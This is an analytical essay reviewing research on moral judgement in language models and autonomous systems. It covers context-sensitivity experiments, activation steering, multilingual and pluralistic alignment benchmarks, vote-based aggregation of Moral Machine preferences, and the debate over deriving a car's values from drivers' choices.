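Here a* is the option that breaks the rule. Each probability comes from 60 answers, ten for each combination of three question formats and two orders of the options. If a model chooses to kill the leader in 15 of the 60 answers to the base version and in 24 when the hostages are family, its shift is 0.40 − 0.25 = 0.15.

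In the base versions, 19 of the 22 models usually followed the rule. Added context made nearly all of them more likely to break it, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points. Models that were stricter at first shifted about as much as the others, so a developer could not assume that a model which rarely breaks rules will still follow them when given a reason not to.

Sensitivity to context rose in newer versions of open models such as Llama and DeepSeek, but fell in newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic. GPT-5.1 shifted by only about 4 to 5 points. The researchers had switched off its step-by-step reasoning to make the models comparable, but switching it on changed the shifts by less than 2 points. For Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, reasoning lowered the consequentialist shift from 17.5 to 11.6 points and otherwise made little difference.

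### The comparison with 132 people

Sauter and Schirmer also gave 20 of the dilemmas to 132 people. Each participant saw one version of each dilemma and chose between the same two options. The researchers treated the share of people who chose to break the rule as equivalent to a model's probability of breaking it. I calculated the model averages below from the company averages that the researchers report for the 108 dilemmas with all three variations.

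| Added context | Shift in people (95% interval) | Average shift in 22 models |
|---|---|---|
| Consequentialist | 0.083 (0.04 to 0.13) | 0.10 |
| Emotional | 0.105 (0.04 to 0.18) | 0.06 |
| Relational | 0.122 (0.05 to 0.19) | 0.05 |

People's judgements shifted most when the case involved someone close to them, while most models' judgements shifted most when the text stated the benefits of breaking the rule. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was an exception, with larger shifts in response to emotional and relational context.

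The human order is uncertain because the three intervals overlap almost completely. About 86% of the participants were European, and all were told to follow their gut feeling. Sauter and Schirmer suggest that this instruction may explain the weaker response to consequences, because people tend to need more deliberation to weigh outcomes than to react to a relative in danger. If so, the same people might respond more like the models with more time to think. The two columns also cover different sets of dilemmas. The relational gap is large enough to take seriously, but it could easily shrink in a survey with more people and all the dilemmas.

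Models and people differ more in individual cases than on average. One dilemma is whether to ban a controversial user from a social media platform. Some models reversed their answer completely when the text mentioned the harm that a ban would prevent, whereas people shifted only moderately. In another, soldiers have orders to stand down while civilians are at risk. All three variations shifted people's answers a great deal but hardly shifted the models'. The researchers suspect that training models to follow instructions leads them to treat an order as decisive even when other considerations matter. They offer a similar explanation for assisted death, where vivid descriptions of agony influenced people but left most models' answers unchanged.

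### Whether the same cases move people and models

A model might become 12 points more willing on average to break rules for relatives, as people did, but change its answers in different dilemmas than people do. Sauter and Schirmer therefore calculated the correlation between human and model shifts across the 20 dilemmas. They also sorted answers to the base versions into "follow the rule", "break it" and "too close to call", and checked how often a model agreed with people.

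GPT-4o mini agreed with people most often, in 13 of the 20 base cases, while GPT-5.1 agreed in 9. OpenHermes 2.5, a small model built on one of Mistral's, agreed in only 7, but its shifts in judgement had some of the highest correlations with people's, at 0.52 for consequences and 0.61 for emotion. The researchers conclude that a model can match people's judgements of the base cases without responding to context as they do, and vice versa.

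That is true of individual models, but the paper goes too far in calling the two abilities "largely detached". Its appendix more cautiously calls them "partially decoupled". I averaged the three correlations reported for each model, and across the 22 models these averages had a correlation of about 0.6 with agreement on the base cases. Some of the link may be an artefact, because when people and a model both strongly favour breaking the rule in the base version, neither can shift much further. Still, agreement on base cases seems to be some evidence of agreement on shifts, though a developer couldn't rely on it for a particular model.

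The survey was also too small to measure how people's shifts differ from one dilemma to the next. If the versions were spread evenly, about 33 people judged each, so the measured shift for one dilemma has a standard error of about 11 or 12 percentage points. Across the 20 dilemmas, the measured shifts for consequences had a standard deviation of about 11 points (the mean divided by the reported effect size), no more than expected from chance. Even a model that responded to consequences exactly as people do could therefore have had a correlation near zero. The relational shifts had a larger standard deviation, about 16 points, so their correlations are somewhat more informative. They ranged from −0.24 to 0.47 and were positive for 18 of the 22 models.

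### Turning sensitivity up and down

Sauter and Schirmer found that they could also adjust a model's sensitivity directly. They recorded the internal activations of Llama 3.1 8B, the numbers that it computes as it processes text, for pairs of base and varied dilemmas. Subtracting one set from the other and averaging over many pairs gave a direction s for each type of context, with more weight on pairs in which the variation had moved the model towards breaking the rule. When the model read a new dilemma, they changed its activations from h to

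h + αs

and rescaled the result to its original length. Positive values of α increased the shifts, while negative values reduced them and could even reverse them. The cost was a drop of about 1 to 3 percentage points on tests of general ability.

This would be useful to a developer who wants a legal assistant to ignore family ties and a personal assistant to consider them. But the same adjustment worked across dilemmas about quite different rules, so the model may be responding partly to a general kind of language, such as the language of suffering, and not to whether suffering matters in the particular case. The experiment tested only one small model and can't settle this.

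### What is right and what people do

Relationships affected the models' answers less than they affected survey respondents' answers, but this may not be because models fail to represent loyalty. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) tests this with stories about someone who witnesses an assault, a fraud or a burglary. The researchers used four levels of seriousness for the crime and four levels of closeness between the witness and the offender, from strangers to family. They asked each model whether it is right to report the crime, whether people would report it, and whether the model itself would.

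Counting the different wordings, there were 1,296 prompts. They ran each one three times on each of six models: Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 mini, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3 30B. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models.

The models' predictions of what people would do depended heavily on the relationship. They predicted reporting in only about half of all cases, and less often for friends and relatives. But when the question was whether reporting is right, the typical rate of "yes" exceeded 90% for every model, and the answers about what the models themselves would do were similar. In a case where the burglar was the witness's best friend, o3-mini's answer was that reporting him is right because burglary is a serious crime, but that loyalty would stop people from doing it.

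The paper calls this a structural inconsistency. I don't think it is one, because a moral judgement can differ from a prediction of people's moral choices without contradicting it. There would be a problem only if people's *judgements* also became more lenient towards friends and relatives while the models' judgements did not.

This is hard to find out by asking "Is it right to report it?" Someone can think it right for a mother to report her son and also think it acceptable for her to stay silent. They would answer "yes" for both strangers and relatives, even though the relationship greatly affects what they would condemn. Asking whether it is *wrong not to report* the crime would test this better.

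The researchers compared the models' predictions of behaviour with answers from people, but used only four annotators and 80 cases. The rankings matched closely (a correlation above 0.90), although the predicted rates were off by 23 percentage points on average. According to the paper, however, the annotators decided whether each crime *should* be reported, while the models predicted whether people *do* report it. If this description is accurate, people's verdicts may have varied with closeness much as the models' predictions of behaviour did. That would be more interesting than the result the researchers set out to check, but four annotators are too few to establish it.

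The gap between what a model says someone should do and what it predicts they would do matters for a chatbot that gives advice, whatever people's own verdicts are. If a woman asks what to do about her brother's fraud, the chatbot would probably tell her to report him, even though it can also predict why she won't. The researchers suggest that the training that turns a language model into an assistant may contribute to this gap. They compared differently trained versions of OLMo, an open model, and found that the choice of training and the model's size both affected the gap.

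### Relevant facts and irrelevant wording

A model that responds to relevant facts may also respond to irrelevant wording. Sauter and Schirmer cite earlier findings that models gave different moral verdicts when someone paraphrased a case or changed its formatting. The 60 answers for each dilemma therefore came from several question formats and both orders of the options. If a model favours whichever option comes first, averaging over both orders cancels the effect.

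Averaging across question formats reduces the effect of any one format's quirks but also hides them. Suppose a model breaks a rule in 10% of answers to one format and 70% of answers to another. The average of 40% looks like moderate reluctance, but the model's verdict depends mostly on the format. An ordinary user asks once, in one format, so the average can misrepresent the answer they are likely to get.

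The variations also need a control for length, as Sauter and Schirmer acknowledge. The consequentialist and emotional versions were on average 10 to 12 words longer than the base versions, while the relational ones were only one or two words longer. Nobody tested whether adding ten irrelevant words would change the models' responses. It might not, but the difference in length is a possible reason why relational changes affected the models least.

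A good control would keep the striking word but make it irrelevant. In the hostage case, one could write that the hostages are strangers and that the reader's family lives abroad. Suppose a model chooses to kill the leader in 25% of answers to the base version, in 40% when the hostages are family, and in 38% when the family merely lives abroad. The mention of a family would then account for 13 of the 15 added points, and the reader's relationship to the hostages for only 2.

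Refusals can create a false shift too. When a model gave no valid answer to a dilemma in a particular format, the researchers recorded a probability of 0.5 for that format. A model that refuses to discuss the base version but firmly rejects killing the leader in the relational one would therefore seem to have become stricter, even though it may have had no initial verdict. Most models refused or gave invalid answers less than 5% of the time, but Llama 2 did so much more often.

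### From performance to competence

These controls would help show which considerations a model responds to, and so whether it has moral competence or only good moral performance. Haas and colleagues describe three challenges in testing this: the facsimile problem, moral multidimensionality and moral pluralism. Multidimensionality means that a good verdict can depend on many considerations at once, some moral and some not. Pluralism matters because companies deploy the same models in societies with different norms.

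The facsimile problem affects Sauter and Schirmer's test less than it would affect a test based on trolley cases, which people have discussed online for years. Their base dilemmas came from a less famous dataset published in 2023. All the models except Llama 2 could have encountered it in training, but the researchers found no sign that people had widely discussed the cases online. Multidimensionality is a larger problem for the test. Each variation added only one consideration, so the test could not detect feature interactions among the added considerations. A model might weigh a brother's interests and the public's safety sensibly when each arises alone, but still go badly wrong when protecting the brother endangers the public.

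Haas and colleagues call for both adversarial and confirmatory tests. The version with the family abroad could serve as an adversarial test, since a model that reacts only to emotive words would fail it. A confirmatory test might check that a model's verdict changes when only a relevant fact changes.

Both kinds of test still give the model a neat description of the case. Kilov and colleagues object that researchers rely too much on such prepackaged scenarios. In the hostage dilemma, almost every word matters, so the model can overlook very little. Outside a test, someone might ask a chatbot to shorten a letter to tenants about a new carpet, and the letter might mention in passing that the boiler gives people headaches. The chatbot's most important moral task is to notice that the boiler may be leaking carbon monoxide, without a question about right and wrong to draw its attention there.

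A test of whether language models can pick out morally relevant facts has to mix those facts with irrelevant ones without marking them. A model that does well on ordinary dilemmas may still fail such a test. Citing Kilov and colleagues, Sauter and Schirmer conclude that models often fail to pick out morally salient features as people do. In Sauter and Schirmer's own results, some models changed their verdicts when a variation only repeated what was already obvious, such as by adding emotional details to a life-and-death crisis, while people's verdicts stayed the same.

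*Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 on the ethical competence of language models. It found that evaluations focused mainly on whether models match human judgements of carefully chosen scenarios. Tests that go further do not all measure the same thing. MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence* notes that benchmarks define moral competence differently and so reach different conclusions about what models can do. A claim that models are good or bad at moral reasoning therefore means little without the definition used.

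One response is to grade a model's reasoning as well as its verdict. *MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark for this, which was revised in June 2026. It evaluates the steps a model takes to reach a conclusion and allows for more than one moral outlook. In an article on the benchmark, also titled *MoReBench*, Handoko, Siegel and Lee (2026) present it as a way to distinguish coherent moral reasoning from surface-level compliance.

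Written reasoning is better evidence than a verdict alone, because it can show that a model has missed something or contradicted itself. But people's answers about Denise and Frank showed that the reasons someone gives need not be what produced the verdict, and the same may be true of a model trained on human text. If a model's explanation for reporting a burglary is that the victim may be in danger, a tester can rewrite the case so that the house is empty and see whether the verdict changes.

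## Whose norms a machine would follow

A machine that judges by the right considerations must still weigh them, and communities weigh them differently. Suppose two communities of equal size share a hospital, which wants software to suggest whether a doctor with bad news should tell the patient or the family first. In some cases, the family has asked to hear the news first. People in one community think doctors should respect this request, so it has a weight of +1 in favour of telling the family. People in the other resent such requests, so the weight there is −1. If the case is otherwise evenly balanced, the logistic formula gives 1/(1 + e^(−1)), or 73%, as the share of the first community that would tell the family first. The share in the second is 27%.

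If a developer pools all the answers, half of them favour telling the family, so the best-fitting weight is 0 and the model predicts 50%. This is correct for a person picked at random from the whole hospital, but not for one picked from either community. The zero weight also means the request has no effect on the prediction, although people in both communities think it matters. Collecting more answers would only make the developer more confident that the weight is 0.

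Pooling is also inaccurate when the groups differ in size. If the first community makes up 80% of the patients, about 64% of all answers favour telling the family, and the pooled weight is 0.57. The prediction is somewhat too low for the majority and much too high for the minority. The 2017 simulator study pooled its drivers' choices in the same way.

### Letting everyone's model vote

One response is to fit a model to each person and let the models vote. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, built such a system from 18,254,285 choices that 1,303,778 people had made on the Moral Machine website. It works in four steps:

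1. Ask each voter to choose between pairs of outcomes.
2. Fit weights β to each voter's choices, so that the probability of preferring outcome x to outcome z is Φ(β·(x − z)). (Φ is an S-shaped curve much like the logistic one.)
3. Average the weights of all the voters.
4. When a dilemma arises, choose the outcome with the highest score under the average weights.

The third step saves time, because a car can't run 1.3 million models in an emergency. Noothigattu and colleagues also proved that, for a model of this type, the outcome with the highest score is a winner under a large family of voting rules, so the developer doesn't have to decide which of those rules is fairest.

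To check how much the averaging loses, the researchers compared the averaged model's choices with a vote based on the individual models. The two agreed in 98.2% of test cases with two options and 95.1% of those with ten. However, this comparison assumes that the individual models are accurate, and they were probably poor. Each voter had made about 14 choices, from which the system had to estimate 23 weights. In a simulation with 20 weights per voter, the system found the right winner in only 74.6% of cases, even with 30 choices from each voter. The researchers suggest that much of the error cancels out across voters, and report that later work improved the individual models by assuming that voters resemble one another.

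Averaging doesn't help the hospital, because the average of +1 and −1 is again 0. It can also leave a minority with less influence than its size would suggest, as Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) show in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* They imagine a majority and a minority whose members all agree within their group. One can draw each group's weights as an arrow, with an angle φ between the two. If the minority makes up a share α of the population, the average points in a direction at an angle ψ from the majority's arrow, where

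tan ψ = α sin φ / ((1 − α) + α cos φ)

If the possible dilemmas are spread evenly in all directions, the minority gets its way in a fraction ψ/φ of the disputed cases. For a minority of 30%, the formula gives these results:

| Angle between the groups | Cases on which they agree | Disputed cases the minority wins |
|---|---|---|
| 60° | 67% | 28% |
| 90° | 50% | 26% |
| 150° | 17% | 13% |

The minority's share falls furthest below 30% when the groups disagree most. But deciding each case by majority vote would be worse for the minority, because it would lose every dispute. Averaging lets the minority win some cases that matter a great deal to it and very little to the majority.

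Averaging people's reported weights also gives them a reason to exaggerate. Feffer and colleagues show that the majority can always report false weights that make the average match its true preferences. There isn't always a stable outcome, in which neither the majority nor the minority would gain by changing its report, but whenever there is one, the majority wins every dispute. Visitors to a website are unlikely to coordinate like this, but a car manufacturers' association could.

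A machine could also pick one person at random for each decision and follow that person's preferences. A 30% minority would then win 30% of disputes, and nobody would gain by lying about their preferences. But two families at the hospital could make the same request on the same day and get different answers because of the lottery. The method would, by design, violate the common philosophical principle that like cases should be treated alike.

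Voting seems more promising when the voters are familiar with the decision and affected by it. Noothigattu and colleagues describe an application with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that decides which organisations receive donated food. The voters were a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and employees. Many made up to 100 choices, and the models built from their choices predicted about 90% of comparisons correctly.

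### One model for each community

The developer could instead give each community its own model. In the hospital example, this solves the original problem, because one model predicts 73% and the other 27%. Both models are simple, and the only extra input is the patient's community.

That input is hard to supply when a patient has ties to several communities. One might have grown up in the first community, married into the second and now worship with neither. If the software adds the two weights together, it gets 0 and returns the pooled answer. If it treats every combination of memberships as a separate community, it soon has too little data on each. Ten yes-or-no memberships give 1,024 combinations, so a survey of 10,000 people would average about ten people per combination.

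Each community also contains minorities. Even where the figure is 73%, some people may always want the opposite, as with the drivers in the simulator. If so, the community's model fails them just as the pooled model failed both communities. A patient who left her parents' village to escape their control might get the answer her parents would have wanted.

When a decision mainly affects one person, it is much better to ask that person. The hospital could ask each patient on admission whom the doctor should tell. A car can't do this when a choice that suits its passengers kills a pedestrian from another community. Separate models for each community would give two answers, and the developer would still need a rule for choosing between them.

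Researchers have applied the same idea to language models. In Modular Pluralism, several models stand in for different communities, and another model summarises or combines their answers. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) objects that this assumes each model represents its community well, which is hard to test. A developer who knows that a community makes up a third of the population can give its model a third of the weight, but that doesn't help if the model reproduces a stereotype of the community's views.

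### What happens when the language changes

A chatbot could perhaps use the language of a prompt to tell which community's norms to follow. In *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems*, Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024) tested whether models prompted in a language already give the answers favoured in the countries where people speak it. They wrote 460 dilemmas in the style of the Moral Machine, translated them into 107 languages, and presented each dilemma's two options in both orders, giving 98,440 prompts. They tested 19 models, including GPT-4 and several versions of Llama, all of which are now old.

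For each model, the researchers recorded six proportions, one for each of the Moral Machine's main factors, such as how often it spared humans over pets. They measured misalignment as the distance between these six proportions and the human ones:

MIS = √(Σ(p_human − p_model)²)

The score runs from 0 to √6, or about 2.45. Only three models, all versions of Llama 3 or 3.1, scored below 0.6, which corresponds to a gap of about 24 percentage points on each of the six preferences. GPT-4o mini did worst because its preferences were nearly all-or-nothing. For example, it spared humans over pets every time.

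The method may explain part of this result. The researchers set the models' "temperature" to zero, which makes a model give its most likely answer instead of varying its answers at random. A model that assigned a probability of 74.5% to choosing the younger group in every dilemma, in line with Moral Machine visitors, would choose that group 100% of the time at this setting and so appear extreme. The test therefore can't fully distinguish a model that doesn't represent human disagreement from one that does but outputs only the majority view. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) also describes models' Moral Machine preferences as exaggerated and almost deterministic.

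The models' answers varied with language. For Llama 3.1 70B, the best-aligned model, misalignment was 0.38 in Chinese, 0.58 in English and 0.68 in Spanish. Most models showed no significant link between misalignment and a language's number of speakers. Some of the variation could reflect sensitivity to wording rather than to culture. When Jin and colleagues paraphrased the dilemmas in 14 languages for two models, pairs of paraphrases produced the same choice only 81% of the time.

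A user's language is also a rough guide to their country. A Spanish speaker could be in Spain, Mexico or another country, and the translations didn't distinguish dialects. To compare models with countries, the researchers had to weight each country's languages by their number of speakers.

Larger models seem to come closer to average human preferences. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) tested 75 model configurations with 0.27 billion to 1,000 billion parameters and found that alignment improved steadily with size. But a model could match the worldwide average perfectly without matching the preferences of any single country, as the pooled model in the hospital shows.

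### The language in which a model reasons

A model can be given a question in one language and reason about it in another. To separate the effects of the two, Li, Kang and De Bie (2026), in *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, had nine models judge each story in all four combinations of input and reasoning language, using English and Chinese. The stories were 847 personal conflicts from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, and 1,048 dilemmas adapted from a Chinese collection.

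In one story, wealthy parents refuse to support their son's pregnant girlfriend unless she takes a paternity test. One model condemned the parents in English and supported them in Chinese. When the story was in one language and the reasoning in the other, the model's verdict matched the one it had given in the language of the reasoning. Across all nine models, changing the language of reasoning shifted the verdicts by 7.2 percentage points on average, compared with 3.5 for changing the language of the story.

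The instruction to reason in Chinese also described the model as a native Chinese speaker, so the persona may account for some of the shift. The researchers ran a separate control for this. Either way, a user who sees only the final answer may not know that the model reasoned in another language or that this affected the verdict.

The shift doesn't show that models adopt Chinese norms when they reason in Chinese. The single-language tests covered thirteen models, which on average condemned the person in 29.7% of the Chinese stories, well below the 50% in the human labels. Most became even more lenient when both the story and the reasoning were in Chinese, so their overall rate moved further from the labels. The labels are imperfect because Li and colleagues derived them from the "right choice" in multiple-choice questions and didn't survey people about the rewritten stories. Still, the results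 don't support the hope that a model that answers in someone's language will judge by that person's norms.

### Where people disagree

In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tested whether models reproduce disagreement within one community. They had a language model rewrite posts from one Reddit forum so that other models would be less likely to recognise the source. They then kept only the 7.2% that the model never identified as coming from the forum. This left 1,618 dilemmas with 51,776 human judgements, an average of 32 per dilemma.

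The researchers asked each of ten models about a dilemma as many times as there were human judgements of it, then compared the human and model shares of "acceptable" verdicts. If 60% of people found an act acceptable and a model did so in 90% of its answers, the gap was 30 percentage points. The gap was about 25 points for the GPT models, the best-performing family, and 22 for a panel that mixed answers from all the models.

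Models matched people well where at least 90% of commenters agreed. In the most divided dilemmas, the gap between model and human verdict rates rose to about 34 points for the GPT models and 30 for the panel, because models often gave the same verdict nearly every time, usually "acceptable". Some increase is inevitable for a system that always states one view. If it always gave the majority verdict, its gap would be 5 points when 95% of people agree and 45 points when 55% do. The result therefore shows that the models' answers gave little sign of how divided people were, but not that their verdicts on hard cases were unreasonable.

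Russo and colleagues point out that people probably want moral advice most when the answer is not obvious. They don't need a chatbot to tell them that stealing sweets from a toddler is wrong.

Telling the models whom to imitate didn't help. The researchers assigned them ages and genders in the proportions that forum users had reported, or gave them scores for age, gender and politics inferred from users' other comments. The gaps were 29 and 27 points, slightly larger than for the best models without such instructions. The labels may have been inaccurate, but the result suggests that naming a community in the prompt may not be enough to make a model judge as that community does.

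The researchers also compared the values that people and models mentioned in their explanations, using a list of 60. The ten most common values made up 81.6% of mentions by models and 35.2% of mentions by people. Autonomy alone made up 22.3% of the models' mentions, compared with 5.5% of people's. The human explanations came from many people, so they should vary more than any single model's, but the difference is still large.

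To reduce the gap, Russo and colleagues gave the models a different set of values for each answer, drawn at random according to how often people mention those values when discussing the topic. The average gap fell from 22 to 8 points, and in the most divided dilemmas from 31 to 5. The second figure is weaker evidence for the method, because tossing a coin would also come close to an even split. The fall in the overall average suggests that the method also helps with the harder task of identifying which dilemmas divide people. However, it requires human explanations for each topic, and these came from one English-language forum.

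The method also shows a range of judgements only across many answers, and a user usually receives one. If 32 people ask the same question and the system tells half of them that their conduct was fine, it has reproduced the disagreement, but none of them has learned that people disagree.

### Presenting the range of reasonable views

A chatbot can instead put several views in one answer. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) calls this "Overton pluralism", after the Overton window, the range of views a society finds acceptable at a given time. In the hospital, the chatbot would explain why some families expect to hear bad news first and why other people consider this a breach of the patient's privacy, and would leave the decision to the doctor.

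Measuring how well an answer represents different views requires a list of the views it should include. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) describes two recent benchmarks. OvertonBench uses human judgements to score how many viewpoints an answer represents. PluralEval extracts opinions from people's discussions, groups similar ones together, and uses a model to check which groups an answer expresses.

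How a benchmark counts views affects how much weight minority views get. Suppose 60% of people hold one view of a question, 25% a second, 10% a third and 5% a fourth. An answer that gives the first two covers half of the views but represents 85% of the people. A developer who wanted to maximise the share of people represented would have little reason to include the view of the 5%, even if they are the people the decision affects.

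A bland answer is not a pluralistic one, because it can avoid offending anyone by describing views too vaguely for their supporters to recognise. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) reports that models with higher scores on OvertonBench, a benchmark of pluralism, tended to be somewhat less politically neutral.

Some models will also argue for only a narrow range of political positions. *POW* (2025), which measured this range, found that most of the models it tested would not or could not present authoritarian views, or views that were economically right-wing and socially liberal. Most would argue for positions more extreme than their own left-liberal defaults. Refusing to argue for authoritarianism may be deliberate and defensible, but free-market liberalism is a mainstream position in many countries. The range widened between Llama 2 and Llama 4, to as much as half of the political map.

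Older tests found a similar slant in moral outlook. Tlaie (2024), in *Exploring and steering the moral compass of Large Language Models*, gave eight models a questionnaire about moral values, 20 times each. The answers from all except Llama 2 resembled those of young, educated Western liberals, who emphasise care and fairness over loyalty, authority and purity. More recently, MoReBench, by Chiu and colleagues, included 150 examples that test whether a model can reason within each of five ethical theories. Models favoured some theories, such as a form of utilitarianism and Kant's ethics of duty. Both are Western, so a model that presents them as the two sides of a question may leave out what matters most to its user.

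Describing several views is also easier than accommodating them. *How much of a pluralist is ChatGPT?* (2026) compared four chatbots, including ChatGPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, with 335 people on a survey about conflicts of values. The chatbots were better than people at seeing merit in both sides, but they were about as willing as people to let the disagreement persist, and less willing on some issues, including capital punishment.

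Training can help models cover a wider range of views. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning* reports that fairly small models trained to cover the views in human reference answers did better than Modular Pluralism's combination of community models. But someone has to select those reference answers, and that choice determines which views count as reasonable. If the standard is what a society accepts at the time, a chatbot in 1850 would have had to present support for slavery as a reasonable view in some places but not in others.

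Presenting a range of views is also of little use when a machine has to act. A self-driving car, for example, has to act on one view of where to steer.

### Keeping to what nearly everyone accepts

A more cautious design would let the machine act on its own only where people largely agree, and refer everything else to a person. In a hospital, for example, the software might remind doctors not to give test results to strangers, but make no suggestion about sharing them with families.

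The stricter the standard of agreement, the fewer verdicts a machine can act on. In the 42-country trolley study, average approval of flipping the switch was 81%, which would barely meet an 80% threshold and would probably fall short in some countries. Requiring agreement in every community separately is stricter still. If each of 20 communities had an independent 95% chance of supporting a verdict, all 20 would support it only 36% of the time (0.95^20). Real communities influence each other, so the chance would usually be higher, but adding communities can never increase it.

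A machine that makes no moral judgement is not always neutral. If medical software makes no suggestion, the doctor will probably follow the hospital's usual practice, which may suit one community and not another. If a self-driving car has no rule for choosing whom to avoid, it stays on course and hits whoever is in its path. The designer has to decide what happens by default, and people who dislike the default have reason to object.

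People may also agree on a verdict for different reasons. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, 2026) collected verdicts and supporting reasons from people and language models on 500 moral cases. The models often matched the majority verdict, but they weighed considerations such as harm, respect and promises differently from people. Two communities may likewise both oppose selling a village's old meeting hall, one because ancestors built it and the other because the offer is too low. A machine that recorded only their agreement would not predict that they would split if the buyer doubled the price.

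### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models

Two of the largest developers combine several of these approaches. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic asks them to give balanced information on contested questions and generally not to volunteer opinions on divisive issues. Where moral traditions disagree, Anthropic favours their more cooperative strands and conduct that a wide range of people could accept. It also asks Claude to respect basic norms that most people share, such as those against murder, lying and exploitation, and to avoid false balance.

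The 2025 editions of OpenAI's Model Spec tell the company's models to describe significant views fairly and present the strongest arguments for each. On moral questions, the models should acknowledge relevant laws, social norms and cultural differences. They should give each position attention in proportion to its acceptance and the evidence for it.

Giving views attention in proportion to their acceptance raises the same problem as the hospital case, because acceptance depends on whom one counts. A view about family duties might have the support of 73% of one community, 27% of another and half of the two together. To follow the instruction, a model must estimate which population is relevant, and the user's language is a poor clue. Anthropic's preference for broadly acceptable conduct doesn't use percentages, but it also requires a judgement about whose acceptance matters.

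These documents set out what the companies want, but a model may not follow them consistently. The tests described above mostly covered earlier models, so they can't show how well current ones do.

### When the local norm is unjust

Under several of these designs, a machine would follow the norms of the people it serves. The main objection is that this would strengthen unjust norms. Suppose that in one village, a dead man's land customarily goes to his brothers rather than his widow. A widow asks a chatbot whether she may keep the field she has farmed for 20 years. If the chatbot has learned the village's norms accurately, it will tell her to hand it over.

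Even if the chatbot tells the widow what her neighbours would, it can make a custom harder to escape. She might have found one sympathetic neighbour, whereas the chatbot gives every widow the majority's answer. If people come to accept its advice, the next survey will show even more support for the custom, and a model trained on that survey will recommend it more confidently. Survey data may also leave out the people who suffer most from a norm, for instance because the men of a household answer on everyone's behalf.

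Defenders of local norms reply that a machine has to follow somebody's norms, and that if it doesn't follow local ones, it will probably follow those of a few companies in rich countries. They add that outsiders often misunderstand the customs they condemn. In some villages, the brothers who inherit the land may also have to house and feed the widow for life, so if a chatbot encouraged her to keep the field, she might lose more than she gained. Defenders also argue that a company able to override unjust customs could override harmless ones just as easily.

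This reply is a good argument for learning how a custom works before judging it, but it doesn't show that a machine should defer to whatever most people in a community think. The widow belongs to the village too, as do any neighbours who want to change the custom, and an observer can see that they disagree with it without applying a foreign standard. Better data about what the majority thinks can't settle whether its judgement has any authority over them.

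The objection is also weaker against some uses than others. A chatbot can tell the widow what the custom is, what the law says about it, what the brothers would owe her, and that some people in the village think she should keep the land. It can do this without endorsing or concealing the custom. Software that updates the land register has to enter one owner's name, so it cannot stay neutral.

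## Whether a machine should copy human judgements at all

Designing land-register software to follow village custom assumes that the majority's verdict is a good enough reason to give the brothers the field. Programming a car to choose whom to hit using values fitted to drivers' choices would rest on a similar assumption. Geoff Keeling, a philosopher then at the University of Bristol, challenged that assumption in a 2017 *Commentary* on the Osnabrück simulator study, and the research team replied the following year.

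### From how people steer to how cars should

The 2017 paper states, "There is no ground truth in our ethical intuitions which holds irrespective of context." Keeling took this as a commitment to particularism, and objected that the authors needed an argument to get there from the observation that people's intuitions vary. They would need one, because a class of pupils may give many different answers to a sum that has only one correct answer.

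However, Sütfeld, Gast and colleagues (2018) say in *Response* that they were describing intuitions and behaviour and take no side on particularism. This answers the objection, because their method only requires that people choose differently in different settings. Such differences are reason enough to collect data in the setting where the car will drive. They also repeat that moral intuitions depend heavily on context, which Sütfeld had denied in the press release a year earlier.

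Keeling's other objection is harder to answer. Consider this argument:

1. Most drivers steer away from the child and into the adult.
2. So a car ought to steer away from the child and into the adult.

The second line doesn't follow from the first, because what most drivers do doesn't establish what a car ought to do. Philosophers call this inferring an "ought" from an "is". Adding the premise that cars ought to do what most drivers do would make the argument valid, but Keeling doubts that anyone can defend that premise. A person about to crash has no time to think, whereas the people who design a car's software can take months, so we can reasonably expect better decisions from the designers.

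Sütfeld and colleagues reply that drivers chose similarly with one second and with four, and that their choices at four seconds were too consistent for people whose critical thinking had broken down. But consistency is weak evidence of thought, because reflexes are consistent too. The group's later experiments provide better evidence. People with no time limit favoured children about as strongly as people with four seconds, so time pressure probably doesn't create that preference.

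But an unhurried preference is only a fact about people, so the premise is still missing. Keeling goes too far, though, in saying that what is the case does not even *suggest* what ought to be. If nearly everyone who thinks carefully about an act finds it wrong, they may well have noticed something about it. Their agreement is therefore evidence that the act is wrong, provided that people have some ability to tell right from wrong.

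The authors add that they never meant cars to copy people unreflectively, since higher-level rules can override the values in their model. This largely concedes Keeling's point, because it makes the fitted values provisional and gives authority to whoever corrects them.

### What moral theories leave blank

Keeling would start instead from one of our best moral theories, such as utilitarianism or contractualism, which asks what people would agree to under fair conditions. He compares this with expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice. Nobody would have a car imitate drivers' ordinary decisions, he argues, when it could use a theory that experts have spent decades refining. The theory recommends the action *a* with the highest value of

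EU(a) = Σ p(o | a) · u(o)

where p(o | a) is the probability that *a* leads to outcome *o*, and u(o) is how good that outcome is.

The comparison helps his opponents, because the formula only combines probabilities and values. Somebody still has to supply the values, for example by deciding how long a delay to accept to avoid a scratched door. Utilitarianism has the same gap, since it requires minimising harm but doesn't specify how many broken legs are as bad as a 2% risk of death. Sütfeld and colleagues make this point and add that moral theories contradict one another, with no agreement on which is right. They also note that a utilitarian car might aim for a cyclist with a helmet rather than one without, because she is more likely to survive, and so penalise her for being careful.

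Sütfeld and colleagues propose using data on people's choices to supply starting values where a rule gives only a direction, to identify considerations missing from theories, such as the value of animals, and to show where a theory conflicts with most people's intuitions, so that its defenders can reconsider it. None of these uses requires the premise that Keeling attacked. Their remaining proposal, that data should guide the choice between conflicting theories, does require something like it, because people's choices would then help settle a normative question. So Keeling is right that observed choices have no authority of their own, but programming a car still takes more than theory, as Sütfeld and colleagues argue.

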